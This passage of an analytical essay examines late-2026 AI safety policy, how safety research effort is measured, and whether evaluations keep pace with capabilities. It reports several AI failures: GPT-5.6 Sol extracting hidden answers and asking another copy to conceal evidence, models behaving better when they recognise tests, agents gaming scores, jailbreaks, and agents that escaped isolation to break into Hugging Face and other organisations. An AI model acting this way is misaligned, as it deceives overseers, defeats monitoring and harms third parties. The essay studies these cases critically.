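Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, says that Amodei's rules would let established companies write the regulations and shut out competitors. He also complains that Amodei discusses how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could stop it (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers called the September essay a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock market debut. Anthropic raised $81 billion in that offering on 19 November.

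Amodei replies that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for safety, and that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. The delay in training supports him a little, but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day he announced it, so it isn't clear that investors saw the delay as a sacrifice. One day's trading can't show what he intended or why people bought the shares.

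The rules are easier to judge than the motives. The waiting period would apply to models that advance the frontier, so it would burden the leading companies most and give others a chance to catch up. Mandatory testing by licensed organisations, however, could protect established companies if the tests were expensive or slow, as licences could.

A company that restrains itself also has to watch its competitors. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's September plan, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI and Anthropic also continued to release advanced models that autumn. The companies' leaders may have been insincere, but the prisoner's dilemma predicts the same behavior from companies that would sincerely prefer to slow down together.

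### The antitrust problem

Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break the law. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, mainly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. They argue that a slower pace makes subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

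The plaintiffs do not deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said it "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. They accept that each company is free to slow down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) and that companies are free to ask the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

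To win a case under the Sherman Act of 1890, plaintiffs must first prove that there was an agreement. The act forbids competitors to conspire in restraint of trade, but they may share an opinion. Public praise for an essay is much weaker evidence of a conspiracy than a joint training schedule would be.

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, good intentions may not protect the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the claim that competition itself was too dangerous.

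Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Even if the Justice Department promised not to prosecute, private lawsuits like this one could still go ahead, so Congress would probably have to pass an exemption. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before working on safety. That is true of OpenAI's own work, but the shared standards he proposed in November need other companies to take part. Shared testing methods would be easier to defend in court than a shared limit on model capabilities.

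A statute would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that each obey the same law are not conspiring. Antitrust law also generally lets competitors lobby together for such a statute. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would therefore be legally safer for the companies if Congress required it than if they agreed to it among themselves.

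## How much effort goes into safety research

The claim that safety research lags behind capability work can be about effort or results. Effort is easier to measure, although the available figures are based on different definitions of safety research and different comparison totals.

| Measure | Amount of safety work | Compared with | Period | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles in English | About 2 per cent | All AI articles | 2018–2023 | Very broad definition; data end before the recent growth |
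| Papers at leading conferences | 8.3 per cent | All papers that two conferences accepted | 2026 | Omits most company reports, preprints and blog posts |
| Full-time staff | About 600 technical, 500 non-technical | No matching count of capability researchers | 2025 | Misses people outside known safety organisations |
| Anthropic's compute | About 6 per cent | Its compute for AI research and development | One week in July 2026 | The company's own figure, for a single week |

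### Papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, made the broadest count. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 articles related to AI safety came out between 2018 and 2023. Annual output grew by 312 per cent over that period, but safety articles still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research because the rest of the field was growing too.

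ETO used a machine-learning model to find the articles, with a definition of safety broad enough to include AI security and related concerns. The model sometimes picks out articles on other subjects, and the count leaves out articles that appeared only in Chinese and research that companies keep private. The average safety article had 28 citations, against 16 for the average AI article, which would give safety about 3.5 per cent of all citations.

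Newer data from ETO, for 2019–2024, show how uncertain these estimates are. American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21 per cent, which implies a total of about 56,000. In the older data they contributed to about 13,500, or 30 per cent. The American number should have gone up, because the newer period replaces 2018 with 2024, almost certainly a busier year. ETO has probably revised its model or its information about authors, and a revised model could also change the 2 per cent figure.

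A narrower count from 2026 covers three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers they had accepted since 2019, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety papers, based on their titles and abstracts. The share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, growing especially fast between 2023 and 2024. The number of safety papers rose from nine to 999, even though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS.

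The conferences have a higher share of safety research than ETO found, even though the conference count defined safety more narrowly, putting fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in separate categories. Timing explains some of the difference, because ETO's data end just before the jump in 2024. The rest probably comes from the kinds of research in each total. If 45,000 articles are 2 per cent, ETO's total is more than two million, and it includes many routine uses of AI in fields such as medicine and engineering, where researchers have little reason to write about safety. The conferences mostly publish new methods, so they offer a better comparison with frontier capability research.

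Even the conference count depends on how the model classified borderline work. The model counted 457 papers on "alignment training" as safety research, though such training often makes AI systems more useful as well as better behaved. Without those papers, safety's share for the whole period would fall from 4.2 to 3.4 per cent. Interpretability was the largest safety category, with 657 papers.

Some kinds of safety research hardly appear at the conferences. The count includes only five papers on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, as Hubinger and colleagues did in *Sleeper Agents*. It includes nine on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Much of this research appears in preprints, company reports and blog posts instead, so the count understates how much is being done.

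Company publications give a different picture again. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share had fallen steadily at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at DeepMind. According to the analysis, Anthropic may simply have started to publicise its capability work more. A blog post and a research paper can also represent very different amounts of work. Companies have commercial reasons to keep capability methods secret while publishing safety research, so safety's share of their publications could be far higher than its share of their research.

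### People and grants

In September 2025, a researcher who had listed known safety organisations estimated that they had the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The researcher's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. By these estimates, the number of technical staff, the only ones who do safety research in the strict sense, grew by about 26 per cent a year. At that rate there would be roughly 750 by late 2026.

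The researcher found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people worked on safety. This method misses university researchers who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and one reader thought many Chinese groups were missing. The researcher listed 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but someone who worked there put the number at about 18. The researcher also overcounted by listing Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

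Conference papers suggest that the staff count missed more people than it counted twice. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had an identifiable link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019. The search missed an estimated 10 per cent of affiliations, far too few to explain the difference. Most of the recent growth in safety papers has therefore come from people outside the organisations that a staff count usually covers. Many of them may work on safety only part of the time, which makes it hard to estimate how many full-time staff their work equals.

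Grants for safety research come from a few large sources. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 of the conference papers, while the next most acknowledged philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. The British government announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which tests models as well as doing research. Both amounts are announced budgets, so they don't show how much researchers had spent by a given date.

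### Anthropic's 6 per cent

The companies that build frontier models can spend far more than these funders. In September 2026 Anthropic released figures on how it divides its computing power. About 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The week ran from 13 to 20 July, and safety included alignment, interpretability and evaluations (Infobae, *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo*, 2026).

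Safety's share of the research done by AI agents was 12 per cent. Its share of the rest of Anthropic's research must therefore have been below 6 per cent. One possible reason is that large training runs use enormous amounts of compute but need relatively little work by agents.

Anthropic calls these figures conservative. It counted work that helped safety and capabilities equally as capability work. It also said that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Suppose a company spends $100 million on research compute and $20 million on researchers' pay. If safety gets 6 per cent of the compute and 15 per cent of the pay, its share of the total is 7.5 per cent. Including pay raises safety's share only slightly because compute costs five times as much as staff in this example.

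A company's own figure for one week is weak evidence about the whole year. A large training run that started or finished that week could have changed the share considerably. The figure also predates Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model and move staff to safety work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such numbers, which would make later figures easier to trust.

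Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six per cent of that would be about $360 million, nine times what Open Philanthropy offered in its 2025 call for proposals. This figure is rough because the $5.93 billion may include internal uses of AI other than research, and the sample week fell just after those six months.

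Compute is also only part of a company's budget. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. The same amount of safety compute could therefore be a much smaller share of the company's total spending than of its research compute.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

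The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured "by then". Suppose that this compute was enough for one year, and that OpenAI then tripled its use every year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the company's compute spending has recently grown at that rate. Over four years OpenAI would use 40 times the original amount (1 + 3 + 9 + 27), and a fifth of the original amount would be only 0.5 per cent of that total. OpenAI may have included capacity it had ordered for later years, which would make the promise larger, but it did not explain the calculation publicly.

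OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and that the team never received close to the 20 per cent of computing power OpenAI had promised it. OpenAI has not published figures showing how much the team received.

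Keeping a promise like this depends on decisions about individual projects. OpenAI's researchers apply to top executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company told the newspaper that researchers outside its work on language models often received too few or none. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that long-term, foundational research still got most of the company's compute, but he didn't say how much of that research was about safety.

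OpenAI has disbanded several safety-focused teams over the years. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes Altman as saying that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work. Members of a disbanded team may continue their research elsewhere in the company, but the effort becomes harder to measure from outside.

In August 2026 OpenAI gave another figure of about 20 per cent, unrelated to the promise, for the extra compute that its safety monitoring uses (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out stronger safeguards after the break-in at Hugging Face, including more monitoring of models. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* suggests that companies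 now devote 20 per cent of their resources to alignment, but the article explains why that is wrong.

Under the new system, detectors that need little compute check a model's internal activity for each token, and AI agents examine anything suspicious. This adds about 20 per cent to the compute used to run the models that OpenAI monitors. If those models used half of a company's compute, monitoring would add 10 units to every 100 and make up about 9 per cent of the new total. This extra compute does serve safety, but it is used to monitor models rather than to research how to make them safer.

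### Where safety research ends

Many kinds of research improve both safety and capabilities, as OpenAI's 2022 work on following instructions did. A company can test a model's hacking skills to detect danger, but it can also use the results to learn which training methods improve those skills. Better monitoring may let a company give its agents more freedom, which speeds up all their work, including capability research.

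In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing AI development by reducing the share of compute that companies spend on capability work. Their classification is stricter than Anthropic's because they count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety. They admit a "crisp definition" is hard to give.

The choice of rule can change the result a great deal. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute in the following way:

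| Research | Compute |
|---|---|
| Helps only safety | 4 |
| Mainly helps safety, but also improves capabilities | 3 |
| Helps both equally | 5 |
| Mainly or only improves capabilities | 88 |

Under Dean and Larsen's rule, safety's share would be 4 per cent. Under Anthropic's rule, it would probably be 7 per cent, because the company moves only evenly balanced work to the capability side. A company that counted evenly balanced work as safety could claim 12 per cent without changing its research.

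Dean and Larsen's rule is the better one for checking that a company has slowed down, because it leaves less room to disguise capability work as safety research. But it would be a poor measure of how much safety research gets done, since it could exclude some of the most useful work. If a company reported every category in the table, readers could apply either rule.

The share of compute a company reports for safety depends as much on the total it is measured against as on the rule for what counts as safety. In Dean and Larsen's example of how a company might report its compute, 64 per cent goes to capability research, 4 per cent to other research, 4 per cent to programs that monitor for misuse, and most of the rest to customers. The other research is 4 per cent of all compute but about 6 per cent of research compute. If the company also counted the misuse programs, it could say that 8 per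 cent of its compute went to safety.

Dean and Larsen would make companies log each computing job, publish a breakdown about every two weeks and hire an outside auditor to check it. Companies would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the non-capability category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each used. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capability work, the sample would have a 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent, chance of including at least one capability project. The auditor would still have to recognise it as capability work from the description.

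With stronger auditing, Dean and Larsen think the error could be as low as about 6 per cent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be accurate enough to check a large cut in capability research, such as the fall from 66 to 20 per cent of compute in their main example. But if the 6 per cent refers to all compute, the possible error would be larger than the 4 per cent that goes to other research. An audit could therefore confirm that a company had cut capability research without showing whether its safety research had grown.

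### Which comparison matters

Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose that its research compute grows just as fast and that safety keeps its 6 per cent share:

| Year | All research compute | Safety | Everything else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 6 | 94 | 88 |
| After one year | 400 | 24 | 376 | 352 |
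| After two years | 1,600 | 96 | 1,504 | 1,408 |

Safety compute grows 16-fold in two years, and so does the gap between it and capabilities compute, so the ratio between the two stays the same. Citing only the growth makes safety research sound like it is progressing rapidly, while citing only the gap makes it sound like it is falling further behind.

The gap between safety compute and all other compute is a poor standard, because keeping it at 88 units would mean using 756 of the 1,600 units for safety after two years, or 47 per cent. As total compute kept growing, that share would approach half, regardless of how much safety researchers could use. The growth of safety compute is also a poor standard by itself, because it ignores how much harder the newest models may be to make safe.

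A more useful measure would compare safety research with what each new model needs. Some safety work grows with how much people use a model. If a company must check every action its agents take, twice as many actions need about twice as much monitoring, so a constant share of research effort may be enough. Other work may hardly grow. For example, a method for detecting deception that works on models of any size has to be discovered only once. But if larger models fail in more ways, and each failure is harder to find, even a growing share could be too small. Nobody can tell from the share alone which of these is closest to the truth, because that depends on how well safety methods work on more capable models.

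Safety research also needs things that compute can't replace. METR found that Anthropic develops AI about twice as fast as it did a year ago, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) also reports. At that pace, researchers would have half as long to study each advance. If the number of safety researchers grows by 26 per cent a year, the hours of human work available for each advance would fall to 63 per cent of what they were. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's estimate and the staff growth figure covers the whole field before 2026.

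AI agents may make up for some of the missing hours. Anthropic already seems to use them for this, since safety gets 12 per cent of the compute for agents' research. But agents may speed up capability research even more, for instance because problem-solving is easier to measure than honesty. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not show whether automation helps capabilities more than safety. They propose ways for companies, governments and researchers to track automation.

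Giving safety a higher share of research compute may not mean more safety research. In Dean and Larsen's example, suppose a company cuts capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute, uses the freed compute to serve customers, and leaves safety research at 4 per cent. Safety's share of research compute rises from less than 6 per cent to almost 17 per cent, although safety researchers have no more compute than before. They may still benefit, because the models they have to understand would change more slowly.

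## Whether safety methods keep up with more capable models

A company can devote much of its compute to safety research and still release a dangerous model, so the results of that research matter more than the share of compute it receives. Developers need to measure what a new model can do, reduce its bad behaviour and keep it within the limits people set.

### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. The model itself usually works several times faster than the expert.

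To estimate a horizon, METR pays experts to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve, which has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the expert's time, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time on 30-minute tasks if *b* is 1, but if *b* is 0.5 it would reach that rate only on tasks of seven and a half minutes or less.

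*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If horizons keep doubling every seven months, a leading model two years after o3 would have a horizon of about 20 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a more recent doubling time of four months. At that rate, the horizon would reach about 117 hours over the same two years.

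METR has struggled to write long enough tasks. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take an expert at least eight hours from 14 to 31. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated" because the best models completed most of it. METR warns that this set cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Because strong models fail so few of the tasks, a handful of results can change the estimate substantially.

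The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats uncertainty about human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. But if those completion times were systematically wrong by about as much as experts differ, a horizon could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 10 hours could correspond to a true value anywhere from about four to 23 hours.

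A tenfold increase in an AI model's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

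METR's tasks are easier than much real work because they are self-contained and a computer can check most of the answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is widening.

OpenAI's own figures partly support him. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR had measured a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. OpenAI's agents were therefore about as good at its real research as GPT-5 had been at METR's tidier tasks more than a year earlier. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the task lengths.

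The same figures show rapid improvement. The success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks was only 23 per cent in March, and the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent. A safety researcher could therefore accept Naam's point about current ability and still worry about how little time is left to prepare.

METR updated its measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as the update is called, also says in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. This matters for safety because someone has to design the tests for the next generation of models.

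### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Longer tasks would not solve every measurement problem. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR got three very different time horizons, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

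| How METR scored cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way METR scores cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model solves a 20-hour task honestly in one of six runs, cheats successfully in three and fails in two. Its success rate is 17 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 33 per cent if METR discards the cheating runs, and 67 per cent if cheating counts as success. The model METR tested cheated on several of the longest tasks, where METR has the least data.

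Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do if it followed the instructions, since nobody knows whether it would have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success overstates the model's programming skill, but safety evaluators also want to know whether a model can get around restrictions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts the model level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

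METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This may well be right, but an outside evaluator whose test has failed is in a weak position to contradict a developer.

### When a model can recognise a test

A model that can distinguish a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave well only during tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real conversations. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

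In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported evidence that models not only recognise tests but also behave differently when they do. They trained models to avoid covert rule-breaking, and o3's rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced misbehaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

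METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. METR still found the model's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. The misbehaviour included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might only have become better at avoiding detection.

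That may seem paradoxical, but it follows from how much an audit can reveal. Suppose an evaluator believes there is a 20 per cent chance that a model hides bad behaviour. Well-behaved models pass the audit 90 per cent of the time, and models that hide their behaviour pass 80 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is hiding something is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 18 per cent,

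so the evaluator has learned almost nothing. If only 20 per cent of hiding models could pass, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent. Researchers therefore need audits that a deceptive model is likely to fail, and running a weak audit more often is a poor substitute. METR thinks that checking whether a model has learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to the developer's systems, which testers seldom get before a release.

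The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

### Whether newer models behave better

A better score on a safety benchmark may only mean that a model is more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested this on dozens of models by combining each model's scores on general tests into one measure of capability, then comparing that measure with the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores correlated closely with capability and training compute. TruthfulQA, for example, asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, so a model will do better on it simply by knowing more.

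The paper used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as safety progress. A more truthful model is still an improvement, but developers would have got much of the gain anyway by training a larger model. These scores therefore can't show whether safety research is keeping up. The paper recommended benchmarks that separate safety from general capability.

Researchers have since built benchmarks that measure safety separately from capability. MASK, a 2025 benchmark from several of the same researchers, records a model's answer under neutral conditions, then pressures the model to say something else. A model that knows less can still score well by sticking to its answer. On this benchmark, larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

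Comparisons between model generations also show improvements. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that deceptive responses in typical ChatGPT conversations had fallen from 4.8 per cent with o3 to 2.1 per cent with GPT-5. Britain's AI Security Institute found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that safeguards against biological misuse had become much harder to break. Its experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden request) for one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

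The institute still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The *International AI Safety Report* likewise concluded that safeguards were improving but that users could sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. It recommended several layers of protection. An attack that gets past each of three independent safeguards 10 per cent of the time gets past all three once in 1,000 attempts, but adding layers helps far less if they share a weakness.

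Progress on one kind of misbehaviour also doesn't guarantee progress on others. OpenAI's models became less deceptive in ordinary conversation between o3 and GPT-5, yet GPT-5.6 Sol set METR's record for cheating less than a year later. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi judged it highly intelligent but prone to pursuing what an automated grader would reward instead of what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, not an audit, though METR saw similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol.

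### Anthropic's automated researchers

If safety research is too slow, AI may be able to speed it up. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

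For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open-weight model of two to seven billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the scores and build on one another's work.

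The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score to a method that works on only some of them. A method that closes 50 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 2 per cent on a third has an ordinary average of 34 per cent but a geometric mean of 17 per cent. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability. Each method started from the same small model, so a higher score could not come from switching to a more capable one. This avoids much of the problem that *Safetywashing* described.

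The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In most cases they also did better in Petri, an automated audit that tests the model in simulated situations over several turns. But the fixes were often partial. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

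Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in safety research for ideas on seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. In further runs, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

The researchers acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The people submitted an idea without testing it, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. The comparison is a better guide to cost. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so a full run with five agents would cost about $960, plus computing for training. Eight hours of a human researcher's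 time cost $1,200.

A smaller experiment tested the method on a model closer to commercial ones. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data that raised an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to 65 per cent on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released version, after Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose its training data, so the close scores do not show that this data could almost replace Anthropic's usual training.

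Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the experiment cannot show how well the monitoring would work against agents that were.

A more basic limit is that every failure studied already had a benchmark. An agent can try hundreds of ways to reduce deception once people have agreed on how to measure it, but it has no score to optimise when nobody has noticed the failure. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, which would make each trial slow and expensive. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive later training for other purposes.

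### Systems that went beyond their limits

A model can score well on safety benchmarks and still take unauthorized actions once it has tools and internet access. In the most serious known case of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI's set-up should have isolated them. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored their hacking test. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) cites the attack as an example of models putting good scores ahead of their designers' wishes.

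Anthropic reported a problem similar to OpenAI's at the end of July, when it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. These failures involved ordinary security mistakes as well as the models' behaviour, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that better security would have prevented much of the harm. Better security would not remove the models' tendency to exceed limits, so any remaining gap would still be dangerous.

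In September OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI found the problem before customers used the model, which can count as a success for evaluation. But its training had not solved a problem the company had known about since July.

The number of incidents can't show whether newer models are less reliable. If a company runs ten times as many agents and each is half as likely to exceed its limits, incidents still rise fivefold. Companies also began looking harder for such cases after July. A useful comparison would be to give successive models the same tasks and count how often they exceed their authority. METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol come closest to this. METR noted more attempts to deceive or get around restrictions, but did not have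 a robust measure of the model's overall capabilities.

### Detection, prevention and faster research

Detecting misbehaviour prevents harm only if somebody detects it early enough and acts on it. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the company detected the problem while it could still withhold the model from the public.

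Detection can also get weaker when developers use its results to correct a model. OpenAI's researchers found in 2025 that penalising models for bad intentions in their written reasoning can make misbehaviour harder to monitor without stopping it. METR therefore praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its reasoning. But a fault remains if the developer never acts on what a monitor finds, so developers need another way to fix the behaviour and check that the fix worked.

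Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that AI can help find such fixes, but the benefit for safety as a whole depends on which part of the work is slowest. Suppose people need six weeks to discover a new failure and develop a way to measure it, and another six to find a fix. If AI makes the search for a fix ten times faster, the total falls from 12 weeks to 6.6, which makes the whole process only about 1.8 times faster.

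Capability research may be accelerating by a similar amount. METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has doubled, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI and has ruled out extra compute as the explanation. 80,000 Hours also warns that faster development leaves less time to check each model. If a thorough check takes eight weeks and new models arrive every 24, doubling the pace leaves four weeks to spare, and tripling it leaves none.

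According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence for that acceleration had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. If OpenAI's experience is more typical, safety researchers have more time than the Anthropic figure suggests.

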